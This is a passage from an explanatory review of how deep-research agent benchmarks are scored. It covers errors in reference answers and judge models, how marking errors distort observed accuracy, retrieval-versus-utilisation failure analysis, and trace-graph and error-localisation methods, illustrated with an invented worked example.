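- Three have valid answers that are different from the reference, such as a second book that also fits the description. An agent that gives one of these is marked wrong.
- Three have references that omit other names for the same person or place. A lenient judge might accept these names anyway.

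5% of the questions had a fault, but only 1.5% had a different answer that a good judge following the reference would have to reject. An agent loses the mark on those questions only if it gives the answer missing from the reference.

But the audit could have missed errors. If a reference answer is false and no agent proposes it, the first kind of warning cannot appear. If only one other answer fits, the second cannot appear either. The sample is also small, so even if the audit missed nothing, ten errors in 200 are consistent with an error rate of roughly 3 to 9%.

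Zhao and colleagues corrected the 10 questions before testing their own method, and the corrections could have favoured it. So they repeated the test on 150 other, uncorrected questions. The method improved GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 10.7 points on these, close to the 11.0 points on the corrected set.

Reference answers that are lists or totals seem to be less reliable than those that are single names. In CMASS, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues changed 16 of the 68 reference answers from Total Recall QA and 6 of the 71 from DeepSearchQA, but only one of the 80 from BrowseComp-Plus, to fix a typing error. These numbers are not error rates, because some answers changed when the team revised the question. For BrowseComp-Plus, the team's rules also allowed only typing corrections to answers, so the team would have dropped a question with a false answer.

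### Are some wrong answers only badly formatted?

Liu and colleagues argue that many answers marked wrong are correct apart from their formatting. They put the share at 19.9% for Kimi K2.6, 18.6% for GLM 5.1 and 17.7% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and suggest that removing formatting characters and standardising capitals would get roughly that share marked correct.

The figures come from comparing strings. If M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number of characters in the answer and the reference, the basic similarity is

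similarity = 2M / T

Liu and colleagues also consider whether one string contains the other. They class a wrong answer as a "subtle" error, meaning a difference in capitals or punctuation, if the similarity is at least 0.85. They class it as a "format" error, meaning extra text surrounds the correct content, if the similarity is between 0.6 and 0.85.

Similar strings can be different answers. The years 1987 and 1988 share three of their four characters, so their similarity is 6/8 = 0.75, which counts as a format error. The dates "12 March 1874" and "12 March 1875" have a similarity of 24/26 = 0.92, which counts as a difference in capitals or punctuation. Equivalent answers can also have a similarity of zero, as "20" and "twenty" do. An answer that contains the reference isn't necessarily correct either, because "Edda Quillon or Tomas Breck" contains "Edda Quillon" but gives a second name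 as an alternative.

Another reason for doubt is that GPT-4o had already marked all these answers wrong, and a judge model is supposed to ignore capitals and punctuation. If all of Kimi K2.6's answers classed as format or subtle errors were actually correct, the judge would have wrongly rejected its answers to about 6% of all questions, and its accuracy would be about 75% instead of 69.2%.

Human checks suggest a lower error rate. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 200 randomly chosen marks from their judge, GPT-5.4 mini, and disagreed with one. At an error rate of 6%, they would have expected to disagree with about 12. Their judge and agents were different, so the comparison is not conclusive, but many of the supposed format errors are probably wrong answers. Checking them by hand would settle the question, but Liu and colleagues do not report doing so.

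### How often judge models are wrong

One disagreement in 200 is a rate of 0.5%, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be nearly 3%. Other studies of short factual answers found similar results. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge model agreed with a human annotator on 98.0% of questions with one answer and 99.3% of questions with several.

Error rates are higher for some other kinds of question. *LazyMem* (2026) checked marks on LongMemEval and LoCoMo, two tests of long-term memory for language models. *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026) checked answers that draw on several data tables, and *Beyond Case Law* (2026) checked answers about legislation. The table gives each type of error as a percentage of all marks checked.

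| Answers | Marks checked | Correct answer marked wrong (%) | Wrong answer marked correct (%) | All errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, LongMemEval | 1,300 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Memory, LoCoMo | 3,768 | 7.8 | 0.03 | 7.8 |
| Data tables | 57 | 14.0 | 1.8 | 15.8 |
| Legislation | not stated | 10.8 | 0.9 | 11.7 |

In three of the four cases, nearly all the errors were correct answers marked wrong. According to *LazyMem*, judges rejected answers that had the same meaning as the reference but different wording. In *Beyond Case Law*, some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but less specific than the reference. Judges also accepted wrong answers that contained the right keywords, such as one that named the right person but gave the wrong length of time.

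These rates may not apply to deep-research questions. A name is easier to check against a reference answer than a legal explanation is, and the studies used different judges and instructions. Having a reference answer also makes marking much easier, and *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* reports high error rates when the same judges marked answers without one.

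If a human annotator and the judge both compare an answer with the same false reference, they will agree on the wrong mark. The annotators in *LazyMem* could also consult the original evidence, which let them spot suspect references that a simple comparison would miss. A judge that agrees with people 99.5% of the time may therefore still give wrong marks on the 1.5% of questions where Zhao and colleagues found different valid answers.

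### From true accuracy to observed accuracy

Let *a* be the share of an agent's answers that are really correct. FN, the false-negative rate, is the share of correct answers that get marked wrong, and FP, the false-positive rate, is the share of incorrect answers that get marked correct. The accuracy that a benchmark reports is then

observed accuracy = a(1 − FN) + (1 − a)FP

If a = 0.85, FN = 0.05 and FP = 0.01, this gives

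0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.01 = 0.809

The agent loses 4.25 points to false negatives and gains only 0.15 from false positives, so a true accuracy of 85% appears as 80.9%.

FN is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, and FP is the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. They differ from the percentages in the table above, which are shares of all answers. On the legal questions, people judged 72.0% of the answers correct and 28.0% incorrect. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers, so FN is 10.8/72.0 = 15%. It wrongly accepted 0.9% of all answers, so FP is 0.9/28.0 = 3.2%. The formula gives an observed accuracy of 62.1%, almost 10 points below the true figure.

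Such errors matter more as agents improve. With FN at 5% and FP at 1%, the results for agents of different ability are:

| True accuracy (%) | Observed accuracy (%) | Share of recorded failures that are really correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48.0 | 5 |
| 85 | 80.9 | 22 |
| 95 | 90.3 | 49 |
| 100 | 95.0 | 100 |

Most of the weakest agent's recorded failures are real mistakes, but for an agent with a true accuracy of 95%, about half are marking errors. A perfect agent would score only 95%, so a benchmark on which the leading models already exceed 90% may have less room for improvement than it seems. If the marks are used as training rewards, the same errors penalise correct answers during training.

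If FN and FP are the same for every agent, the ranking does not change, but the gaps shrink. Rearranging the formula gives

observed accuracy = FP + a(1 − FN − FP)

so with the rates above, a true gap of 10 points appears as 9.4. It also allows a correction: subtract FP from the observed accuracy and divide by 1 − FN − FP. For the first example, (0.809 − 0.01) / 0.94 = 0.85.

The rates may differ between agents, however. An agent that gives short, plain answers may have fewer correct answers marked wrong than one that adds explanations. Suppose two agents both have a true accuracy of 85% and an FP of 1%, but FN is 1% for one and 5% for the other. Their observed scores are 84.3% and 80.9%. When *LazyMem* corrected the marks on LongMemEval by hand, the scores of the 13 systems changed by between −2 and +4 points. Researchers need to check a sample of marks for each agent to make such a correction.

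### Sampling error on 830 questions

Even with perfect marking, a score would depend partly on which questions the benchmark happened to include. For an observed accuracy *p* on *n* independent questions, the 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

For p = 0.809 and the 830 questions in BrowseComp-Plus, the formula gives a margin of 2.7 points either way, or a range from 78.2% to 83.6%. The agent's true accuracy of 85% lies outside that range because the formula assumes every mark is right. More questions would narrow the range but leave it centred on the wrong value.

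With 200 questions, the margin of error at the same accuracy is 5.4 points. Zhao and colleagues' method scored 60.5% on their 200 questions, one point more than choosing the most confident answer. That difference is far too small to show that their method is better on this benchmark.

Comparisons are more precise when two agents answer the same questions, because only the questions where their marks differ affect the gap. In Liu and colleagues' results, GLM 5.1 was right and Kimi K2.6 wrong on 109 questions, and the reverse was true on 68. GLM 5.1 therefore leads by 41 of 830 questions, or 4.9 percentage points. The margin of error is 4.3 points either way if the two scores are treated as separate samples, but 3.1 if the agents are compared question by question. GLM 5.1's lead is therefore unlikely to be due to the choice of questions, although neither margin accounts for the possibility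 that the judge treats the two agents' answers differently.

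## What does a trace show when the supporting documents are known?

BrowseComp-Plus labels the evidence documents for each question. A program can compare these labels with the documents in a failed run's trace, without a judge model, to check whether the run missed the evidence documents or found them and still answered incorrectly.

### Scoring a search from document labels

Suppose the Torvay question has four evidence documents: a history of the island's maps, a library page about Marrend's notebooks, the museum's staff page and a news report on the director's appointment. The staff page and the news report name the director, so they are gold documents. An agent then makes six searches:

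| Search | Query | Evidence returned | New documents | Evidence recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first printed map of Torvay | Map history | 1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | Torvay map botanist | Map history | 0 | 1/4 |
| 3 | Ilse Marrend notebooks | Library page | 1 | 2/4 |
| 4 | Harnby Museum history | None | 0 | 2/4 |
| 5 | Harnby Museum director | Staff page | 1 | 3/4 |
| 6 | Harnby Museum staff | Staff page | 0 | 3/4 |

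Evidence recall is the share of the evidence documents that the run retrieved. If E is the set of evidence documents and R is everything the searches returned, then

evidence recall = |R ∩ E| / |E| = 3/4 = 75%

Gold recall, the same calculation for gold documents, is 1/2. The run found three new evidence documents in six searches, or 0.5 per search.

Suppose the agent misreads the staff page and answers with the deputy director's name. This failure is a utilisation gap because the agent had retrieved a gold document. If the run had broken off after search 4, it would be a retrieval gap. Retrieving one gold document is enough to rule out a retrieval gap, because several documents often contain the same answer. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) reports a median of two copies of the answer per question in BrowseComp-Plus and a maximum of ten.

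The two gaps still depend on the outcome label. If the judge wrongly rejects a correct answer from a run that retrieved the staff page, the run counts as a utilisation gap.

### Recall and accuracy across six agents

Liu and colleagues used these measures to compare their six agents. All six used the same search program, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which turns queries and documents into lists of numbers and returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. In the table, context is the amount of text the model had accumulated by the end of a run.

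| Agent | Accuracy (%) | Gold recall (%) | Median searches | Context in thousands of tokens, median (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1 | 78.7 | 14 | 52 (73) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2 | 78.2 | 22 | 68 (93) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6 | 75.4 | 21 | 72 (89) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2 | 63.0 | 19 | 66 (74) |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2 | 64.2 | 30 | 84 (77) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0 | 52.0 | 33 | 86 (83) |

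Accuracy rises almost in a straight line with evidence recall (r = 0.99, where 1 is a perfect straight line and 0 is no linear relationship). Liu and colleagues measured recall after 25 searches, but the final gold recall in the table gives the same correlation. The correlation between accuracy and context is only 0.16.

With only six agents, such figures can be fragile. The 0.16 comes from the mean context sizes, but the medians in the same table give −0.81. Neither figure suggests that agents do better by accumulating more text. The result for recall is more stable, since it stayed at 0.96 or above when Liu and colleagues resampled the questions and left out one agent at a time.

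A more capable model may both write better queries and reason better about the results, so better recall may not be why the stronger agents are more accurate. Liu and colleagues therefore also compared agents on the same questions and found that those that retrieved a gold document were far more likely to be right. Differences in recall accounted for 56 to 60% of each stronger agent's lead over gpt-oss-120b. Some of that share may still come from prior knowledge, since a model that already suspects the answer can search for it by name.

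### Did the agent miss the documents or misuse them?

Retrieval gaps made up 51.6 to 64.1% of failures for five of the six agents. For Kimi K2.6 the share was 48.0%, but it failed on only about 256 questions, which gives a margin of error of 6 points either way, so its failures may well be evenly split between the two gaps.

Excluding unfinished runs makes a bigger difference. Among runs that gave a wrong answer, the share of retrieval gaps falls to 24.4% for Kimi K2.6, and from 56.9% to 39.0% for Tongyi DeepResearch. Liu and colleagues explain the fall for Tongyi DeepResearch by noting that its unfinished runs had often already retrieved gold documents, but excluding such runs would raise the share. Their numbers imply that about 62% of those unfinished runs had found no gold document.

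Kimi K2.6 had retrieved a gold document before giving about three in four of its wrong answers. A developer would work on how the model reads and checks its sources to prevent those wrong answers, and would start with its searches to reduce the unfinished runs.

Liu and colleagues also looked at how close each failed run came. In 55 to 67% of retrieval gaps, the agent had found no evidence documents, which suggests that it was searching in the wrong area. In the rest, it had found some evidence documents but no gold document, as the Torvay run would have if it had stopped after search 4. In 71.4% of Kimi K2.6's utilisation gaps, the agent had retrieved every gold document.

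Because all six agents used the same search program, Liu and colleagues attribute the 27-point spread in gold recall to the agents' queries. The queries probably explain most of the spread, but not all of it. The harness rejected 11.3% of Tongyi DeepResearch's search calls because they were in the wrong format, so those queries never reached the search program.

### What counts as retrieved?

In Liu and colleagues' harness, the model sees an excerpt from every document that a search returns. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) describes an agent, Pi-Serini, that collects up to 1,000 documents per search but at first shows the model excerpts from only five. The model can then request more. With GPT-5.5 as the model, searches returned 94.4% of the gold documents on average. The model saw excerpts from 72.9% of them, and opened or cited 56.1%.

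Hamidi Rad, Bigdeli and colleagues (2026), in *Question's Gambit*, added an opening step to Pi-Serini. The model splits the question into about ten clues, a program searches for each one, and the agent starts with the five documents that best match the whole question. GPT-5.5 then answered 90.5% of the questions correctly. For the 79 failures, the researchers recorded how far any gold document had got:

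| Furthest point reached by a gold document | Failures |
|---|---|
| No search returned one | 3 |
| A search returned one, but the model saw no excerpt | 44 |
| The model saw an excerpt but did not open or cite the document | 9 |
| The model opened or cited one | 23 |

Of the 79 failures, 3 (4%) are retrieval gaps if "retrieved" means that a search returned the document, and 47 (59%) are if it means that the model saw an excerpt. Liu and colleagues' figures are closer to the second definition. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) addresses this ambiguity by adding a third category, selection failure, for runs where a gold document appeared in the results but the agent never opened it.

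Retrieving a gold document doesn't guarantee that an agent saw the answer. Chen and colleagues found that the answer appears in the first 512 tokens of at least one gold document for 86.5% of BrowseComp-Plus questions. For the other 13.5%, an agent that reads only the first 512 tokens of each document can retrieve every gold document and still miss the answer.

Labels for individual pages within a document show more precisely where an attempt failed. With such labels, *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) reports human failure rates of 2.2% for never finding the right document, 4.6% for finding the document but not the page, and 9.4% for answering wrongly after finding the right page.

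### Searches that add nothing

Liu and colleagues divide each run into episodes, each consisting of a search and any documents the agent opens before the next search. Depending on the agent, 77.5% to 93.6% of episodes added no new evidence. Most of these returned no evidence documents, and the rest returned only ones the agent had already found.

Many searches that find no new evidence are unavoidable, because a question has only about six evidence documents on average. If an agent makes 30 searches on a question with six, at least 80% of them can't find a new evidence document. Some of those searches may still be useful. For example, an agent that checks a rival mapmaker and rules her out has made progress, even if no annotator labelled the page as evidence.

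Agents that find gold documents tend to do so early. After five searches, GLM 5.1 had found one in 51.9% of its runs and Tongyi DeepResearch in 28.8%. After 25, every agent was within 10 percentage points of its final figure. Liu and colleagues estimate that a limit of 20 searches would preserve 86.3 to 92.4% of each agent's correct answers. The estimate assumes that an agent stopped early would give the same answer, so the real loss could be larger.

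### Why failed runs are longer

Failed runs were on average 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones. An agent usually searches until it finds what looks like the answer, so this difference doesn't mean that long searches cause failure.

Suppose an agent finds the answer within five searches on half of its questions, and on the other half gives up after 15 searches without finding it. Its failed runs are at least three times as long as its successful ones, but stopping every run after five searches would not make any of the failed runs succeed.

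The traces fit this explanation. Failed runs were longer than successful ones, but their last search to add evidence came only 0.6 to 6.7 episodes later, and most of the extra length came after that search. Hard questions could also produce longer runs and more failures, but when Liu and colleagues compared agents on the same question, those that answered correctly still made 14 fewer searches on average.

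A long run can fail because it reaches a limit. Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, tested GPT-5.2 with a limit of 100 steps. The model retrieved 74.7% of the evidence but answered 45.1% of questions correctly, because 354 of the 830 runs reached the limit and scored zero. Tongyi DeepResearch had a similar problem with its context window. After it first found a gold document, 66.0% of its later episodes added no evidence, but their results still took up space there.

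Changing how an agent searches gives better evidence of cause than comparing finished runs. When Chen and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b from low to high, its searches per question rose from 1.9 to 23.9 and its accuracy rose from 13.4% to 34.6%. The extra reasoning may explain part of the gain, but the additional searches did not prevent it.

Better-directed searching may improve accuracy without many more searches. Hamidi Rad and colleagues' opening step raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 83.1 to 90.5%, while the agent's own searches rose only from 13.5 to 14.5 per question. However, they allowed 900 seconds per question, compared with Hsu and colleagues' 300, so some of the gain may come from the extra time. In *RIVO*, Li, Huang and Yu (2026) try to rescue runs already under way. A small model detects when a search has stalled and changes the main model's word choices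 to steer its next query. This beat strong baselines by up to 4.36 points.

### A repeat on the open web

Liu and colleagues repeated their study with 200 BrowseComp questions and a live search service. They report on the four agents that completed the test within the budget. Nobody has labelled the whole web for supporting documents, so a judge model decided whether the facts gathered in each run were enough to answer the question.

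Accuracy correlated strongly (0.99) with the share of questions for which the judge found the evidence sufficient, but only weakly (0.12) with the number of tool calls. GLM 5.1 was the most accurate, at 64.0%, with about 65 tool calls per question, while DeepSeek V4 Pro made 81 and scored 61.5%. Retrieval gaps accounted for 68 to 88% of failures.

This version covers only four agents, even fewer than six, and loses the main advantage of labelled documents. If the judge model wrongly rates weak evidence as sufficient, it misclassifies a retrieval gap as a utilisation gap.

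### Changing only the search program

Chen and colleagues tested the same models on BrowseComp-Plus with two search programs, BM25 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. BM25 ranks documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight.

| Model | Accuracy with BM25 (%) | Accuracy with Qwen3 (%) | Evidence recall with BM25 (%) | Evidence recall with Qwen3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 61.7 | 79.0 |
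| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 56.6 | 73.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 23.0 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 16.4 | 36.9 |

All four models became more accurate and made slightly fewer searches. Since each model stayed the same, this is stronger evidence that retrieval affects accuracy than a correlation across different agents would be. A score on this benchmark therefore reflects both the model and the search program it uses.

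Meng and colleagues found that BM25's settings in the experiment penalised long documents too little, so the result does not show that matching words is a poor way to search. After they changed two settings, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy with BM25 rose from 25.9% to 50.6%, above the 42.1% it reached with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. They chose the new settings using the benchmark's own questions, which gives BM25 some advantage.

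Hsu and colleagues reached a similar result in Pi-Serini, where GPT-5 with retuned BM25 scored 74.6%. When they regraded Chen and colleagues' original GPT-5 runs with their own judge, the scores rose by 2 to 3 points, to 58.3% for BM25 and 73.0% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. This rise from changing the judge alone is larger than the 1.6-point gap between Qwen3-Embedding-8B and retuned BM25.

### Supplying the evidence

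Chen and colleagues also removed the search and gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents for each question. It answered 93.5% correctly, compared with 35.4% when it searched with the better program. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, rose from 10.4% to 83.3%. Annotators reviewed the questions GPT-4.1 still got wrong and confirmed that the documents were sufficient to answer them.

These gains are probably larger than a better search program alone would produce, because the model received only relevant documents, all at once, and did not have to write queries, choose which results to open or recognise when it had enough information. The test shows that GPT-4.1 can usually work out the answer when given the right documents, but it does not show which part of the earlier search failed.

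In a similar test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 87.5% of questions correctly with all the evidence documents and 87.4% with only the gold ones. They treat 87.5% as a ceiling, but it is a ceiling for GPT-4o, not for the benchmark. GPT-5.4 reached 94.9% while doing its own searching in Vuong and colleagues' harness, which returns short, targeted excerpts.

Supplying documents also helps recent models. GPT-6.1 Sol failed on 34 of the 423 CMASS questions when it searched for itself, and Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found that it answered 32 of these correctly when given the documents. They ran each test only once, so the model might also have answered some of the 34 correctly if it had searched a second time.

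### Citation precision and recall

Evaluators can also use the labels to check the sources an agent cites. Citation precision is the share of cited documents that are evidence documents, and citation recall is the share of evidence documents that the agent cites. If the agent in the Torvay run cites the staff page and an unlabelled page about the museum's history, its precision is 1/2 and its recall is 1/4.

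With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, GPT-5 had a citation precision of 83.4% and a citation recall of 62.3%. Its evidence recall was 79.0%, so it didn't cite some of the evidence it had retrieved. That isn't necessarily a fault, since one source may be enough when two contain the same fact. Qwen3-32B gave citations in about 90% of its answers, but its citation recall was only 6.6% and its precision only 20.0%, so most of the sources it cited were not among the labelled evidence.

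o3 had the highest precision, at 91.8%, but gave citations in only 78.0% of its answers. If answers without citations had counted as zero, its average could not have exceeded 78.0%, so the calculation must leave them out. GPT-5 cited sources in 98.0% of its answers, which makes it more useful to someone who wants to check them.

### Documents without labels

Annotators cannot read every document in a corpus, and the usual scoring treats unlabelled documents as irrelevant. If an agent finds the Torvay director's name on an unlabelled page but misreads it, the run is counted as a failure to find the evidence (a retrieval gap) rather than a failure to use it (a utilisation gap). Such misclassification is probably uncommon on BrowseComp-Plus, where agents that retrieve no gold document almost never answer correctly.

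The problem grows with the corpus. When Chen and colleagues added about 9.7 million web pages to their corpus and used each full question as a query, the share of evidence documents in Qwen3-Embedding-8B's top five results fell from 14.5% to 11.6%. Some of the new pages that displaced them may have supported the answer too. But Qwen3-32B's accuracy when searching with Qwen3-Embedding-8B also fell, from 10.4% to 7.1%, so at least part of the decline in retrieval was probably real.

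For CMASS, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues looked for more relevant documents. They had models assess documents that the tested agents had found, and gave exact copies of a relevant document the same label. The 80 questions from BrowseComp-Plus then averaged 143 relevant documents each. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 85.0% of these questions correctly while retrieving only 12.1% of the relevant documents, which was possible because many of them state the same facts. By a separate measure, the documents it retrieved supported 75.5% of the facts behind the answers.

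Evidence recall is therefore hard to compare between corpora. In Vuong and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4's evidence recall was 94.5% on BrowseComp-Plus but 20.4% on 57 of the benchmark's questions adapted to the 553-million-document collection. Its accuracy fell much less, from 94.9% to 68.4%.

A model can have higher recall than another and still be less accurate. Of the three models tested on the CMASS questions from Total Recall QA, GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest recall (10.6%) but the highest accuracy, while Qwen 3.5 9B had the highest recall (18.6%) but the lowest accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol could answer most of these questions without searching, so it depended much less on what it retrieved.

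## How can a trace be turned into a map of evidence and errors?

Evidence recall shows which documents a run retrieved, but not whether they shaped a later search or the answer. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracks this influence by converting each trace into a graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows called edges. An edge from one search to another means that something found in the first visibly helped form the second.

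### Drawing a run as a graph

Each search query becomes a node, which also holds the results and any pages the agent opened because of them. The question and the final answer have their own nodes, and so does prior knowledge. Four kinds of edge join them:

| Edge | Runs from | Runs to | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint use | The question | A query | The query targets a requirement in the question |
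| Evidence use | A query | A later query or the answer | The later item relies on a fact the search found |
| Failure response | A query | A later query | The agent searches again after a failed or inadequate search |
| Prior knowledge | Prior knowledge | A query or the answer | The content appears in neither the question nor earlier results |

In run A, the words of the first query, "first printed map of Torvay", come from the question, so an edge joins the question to that query. The results name Ilse Marrend. The second query, "Ilse Marrend notebooks", takes the name from those results and the word "notebooks" from the question, so it has an edge from each. The library page and the museum's staff page both belong to the second query's node. The staff page supplies the name Edda Quillon, so the last edge runs from the second query to the answer. The evidence therefore forms a single chain:

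map query → notebooks query → answer

This assumes that the staff page's address appeared in the search results. If it did not, the program assigns the page to the query that best matches the words in the address. It also records prior knowledge as a source, because the agent probably wrote the address itself.

Run B has the same outcome label but a very different graph. Its only query found ferry timetables and has no outgoing edges, and the answer's only incoming edge comes from prior knowledge. Run D has the same graph as run A.

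When several searches have found the same fact, the program keeps the smallest set of sources that accounts for the later query and prefers the most recent. It draws an edge from prior knowledge only when there is no visible source, so run A's graph would look the same even if the model already knew Quillon's name.

### How accurate are the graphs?

Ordinary code extracts the queries, results and page visits. A language model, GPT-5.2 in the main experiments, then goes through the queries one at a time and identifies which earlier results contributed to each. This division of work is needed because GPT-5.2 found only 3.9% of the correct edges when Sang and colleagues had it draw whole graphs in one step.

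To test the full method, two annotators independently labelled 100 traces, and a group of five settled their disagreements. The finished graphs contain 4,109 queries and 7,432 edges. The program's edges matched those in these graphs with an average F₁ of 0.860. With each of three other models in place of GPT-5.2, F₁ ranged from 0.814 to 0.846.

The program scores below its average on evidence edges, which matter most. Its F₁ for these edges is 0.769, compared with 0.957 for edges from the question to a query. About a fifth of the evidence edges it draws are wrong, and it misses about a fifth of the real ones. Its true accuracy may be lower still, because the annotators' screen showed candidate sources for each query, which could have biased them towards the program's choices.

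### Three measures of a graph

The first measure is the shape of the answer's support, and the ideal shape depends on the question. A question with sequential constraints should produce a chain, so the measure is

edges on the longest path to the answer / all evidence edges that lead to the answer

Run A has two such edges, both on the longest path, and scores 2/2 = 1. If an extra search had supplied Marrend's birth year for the notebooks query, three edges would lead to the answer and the score would fall to 2/3. An agent can therefore score lower for gathering more evidence.

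On a question with parallel constraints, evidence should go straight to the answer, so the measure is

evidence edges that end at the answer / all evidence edges that lead to the answer

The chain that earns run A full marks would score only 1/2 here.

The second measure is the share of the question's constraints that appear in the searches supporting the answer. For a sequential question, these are the searches on the longest path, and for a parallel question, they are the searches joined directly to the answer. Suppose the Torvay question has four constraints: the map, the botanist, the notebooks and the director. Run A's queries mention only the map and the notebooks, so it scores 2/4. The director isn't counted, even though the staff page identified the director, because the program looks for matching words only in the queries.

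The third measure is reliance on prior knowledge. For a sequential question, it is 1 if the answer draws directly on prior knowledge and 0 otherwise, so run A scores 0 and run B scores 1. For a parallel question, it depends on how many of the searches supporting the answer contain unsupported information.

Sang and colleagues put the three measures on a common scale and add them with equal weight, counting prior knowledge against the run.

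### Do better graphs go with correct answers?

They tested the score on 1,350 runs, in which five agents each answered 270 questions from BrowseComp, DeepSearchQA and WebWalker (a test of navigating websites). The agents searched very differently. On BrowseComp, the median graph had 103 nodes for MiroThinker, an agent trained for long runs, but only 6 for an agent built on Qwen3-32B.

They measured how well the score separates correct runs from incorrect ones using AUC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct run scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two correct runs score 1.2 and 0.3, and three incorrect runs score 0.5, −0.4 and −1.0. The correct run scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about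 0.83.

They calculated AUC separately for each agent and averaged the five results. Otherwise the score could have had a high AUC just by separating stronger agents from weaker ones. The last column gives the AUC of a simpler predictor that uses only the number of searches and pages opened, the trace length and the share of repeated queries.

| Questions | Shape only | Shape and constraints | All three measures | Simple counts |
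|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (sequential) | 0.714 | 0.816 | 0.855 | 0.775 |
| WebWalker (parallel) | 0.746 | 0.779 | 0.840 | 0.737 |
| DeepSearchQA (sequential) | 0.734 | 0.840 | 0.844 | 0.553 |
| DeepSearchQA (parallel) | 0.771 | 0.830 | 0.856 | 0.541 |

The full score reaches an AUC of 0.840 to 0.856 and predicts correctness better than a judge model that reads the whole trace. On BrowseComp, though, simple counts alone reach 0.775. The results for single agents vary more, from 0.720 to 0.986, and some depend on very few correct runs. The Qwen3-32B agent answered only 4% of the BrowseComp questions correctly, so its AUC of 0.880 is based on six correct runs.

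Question difficulty may explain part of the association, because an easy question can produce both a tidy graph and a correct answer. Comparing runs of the same agent does not rule this out. A high score also does not guarantee a correct answer. Among BrowseComp runs, 55.6% of the highest-scoring third were correct, compared with 8.4% of the lowest-scoring third. A run can score well and still give a wrong answer if a misprinted date passes along a well-formed chain, as in Run C.

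The constraint measure works much better when it counts only the searches that support the answer. When it counts constraints mentioned in any query, its AUC on BrowseComp is 0.459, slightly worse than chance. When it counts only those mentioned in queries on the longest path to the answer, the AUC rises to 0.764. On WebWalker the change is smaller, from 0.568 to 0.680. An agent on a hard question may search for every clue many times without finding an answer that fits, so the number of clues it mentions is a poor predictor of its success.

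Reliance on prior knowledge is a less consistent warning sign. Used alone on the parallel questions from DeepSearchQA, it has an AUC of 0.305, which means that runs relying more on prior knowledge tended to be correct. Each agent answered only 25 of these questions, so the result may not hold more widely.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

A graph shows where the answer's support came from, but not which step introduced a mistake. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched 2,790 traces for those steps. They ran three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in two harnesses on 465 questions from GAIA, BrowseComp and XBench, another search benchmark.

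They divided each trace into spans, stretches of work with one immediate goal. A new span begins when, for example, the agent changes what it is looking for or which candidates it is considering. A retry or a reworded query stays in the same span. In run A, finding the mapmaker, locating the notebooks and identifying the director could be three spans.

A span counts as an error if the agent adopts, relies on or repeats a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affects the answer. A failed search is not an error, and neither is a guess that the agent treats as one. Run B's search for the map is therefore not an error, but its final answer is, because the agent presents a memory as an established fact.

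Two language models proposed error spans, and two human experts then checked each trace. The experts found at least one error in 67.7% of all traces and in 97.3% of those with a wrong final answer. They could see the reference answer, which may have encouraged them to look harder for errors in failed runs. Even in those runs, they marked only 17.4% of spans as errors.

Wang and colleagues also gave each error one of 18 fault types. They had language models explain the errors in their own words, grouped the explanations and edited the groups by hand. The faults fall into six families, shown here with invented examples:

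| Family | Example from the Torvay question |
|---|---|
| Constraint handling | Accepting a later map without checking that it was the first |
| Search and retrieval | Considering only sailors as possible mapmakers |
| Evidence grounding | Naming the director without a source |
| Entity mapping | Confusing two botanists with the same surname |
| Information processing | Copying the deputy director's name from the staff page |
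| Process control | Keeping the first candidate despite contrary evidence |

The annotators marked only 2.9% of retrieval spans as errors, compared with 60.5% of decision spans and 51.8% of spans that produced the final answer. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that most failed runs of most agents never retrieved a gold document, because the two studies count different things. An agent that never finds the staff page has a retrieval gap, but under Wang and colleagues' rules its error comes later, when it gives an answer anyway.

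Gaps in evidence were the most common fault, but traces with them failed less often than traces in which the agent skipped a check or stuck with an early candidate.

### How well do models find the errors?

The researchers selected 1,000 of the traces with errors as a test called TELBench. A model receives the question and the trace's spans, about 12 on average, and must list the spans that contain errors. Suppose the errors are in spans 3, 7 and 8, and the model lists only span 7. Its F₁ is 0.5, and it also fails the separate test of finding the first error.

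The researchers compared a single direct prompt with their own method, DRIFT, which uses a model in several stages:

1. List the claims on which the agent's answer depends, with the span where each first appears.
2. Check whether the trace supports each claim directly, weakly or not at all, or contradicts it.
3. Mark the spans where the agent treats an unsupported or contradicted claim as settled.

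In run B, DRIFT should list the claim that Edda Quillon runs the museum, find nothing in the trace to support it, and mark the final answer.

| Model | F₁, direct prompt (%) | F₁, DRIFT (%) | First error found, direct prompt (%) | First error found, DRIFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
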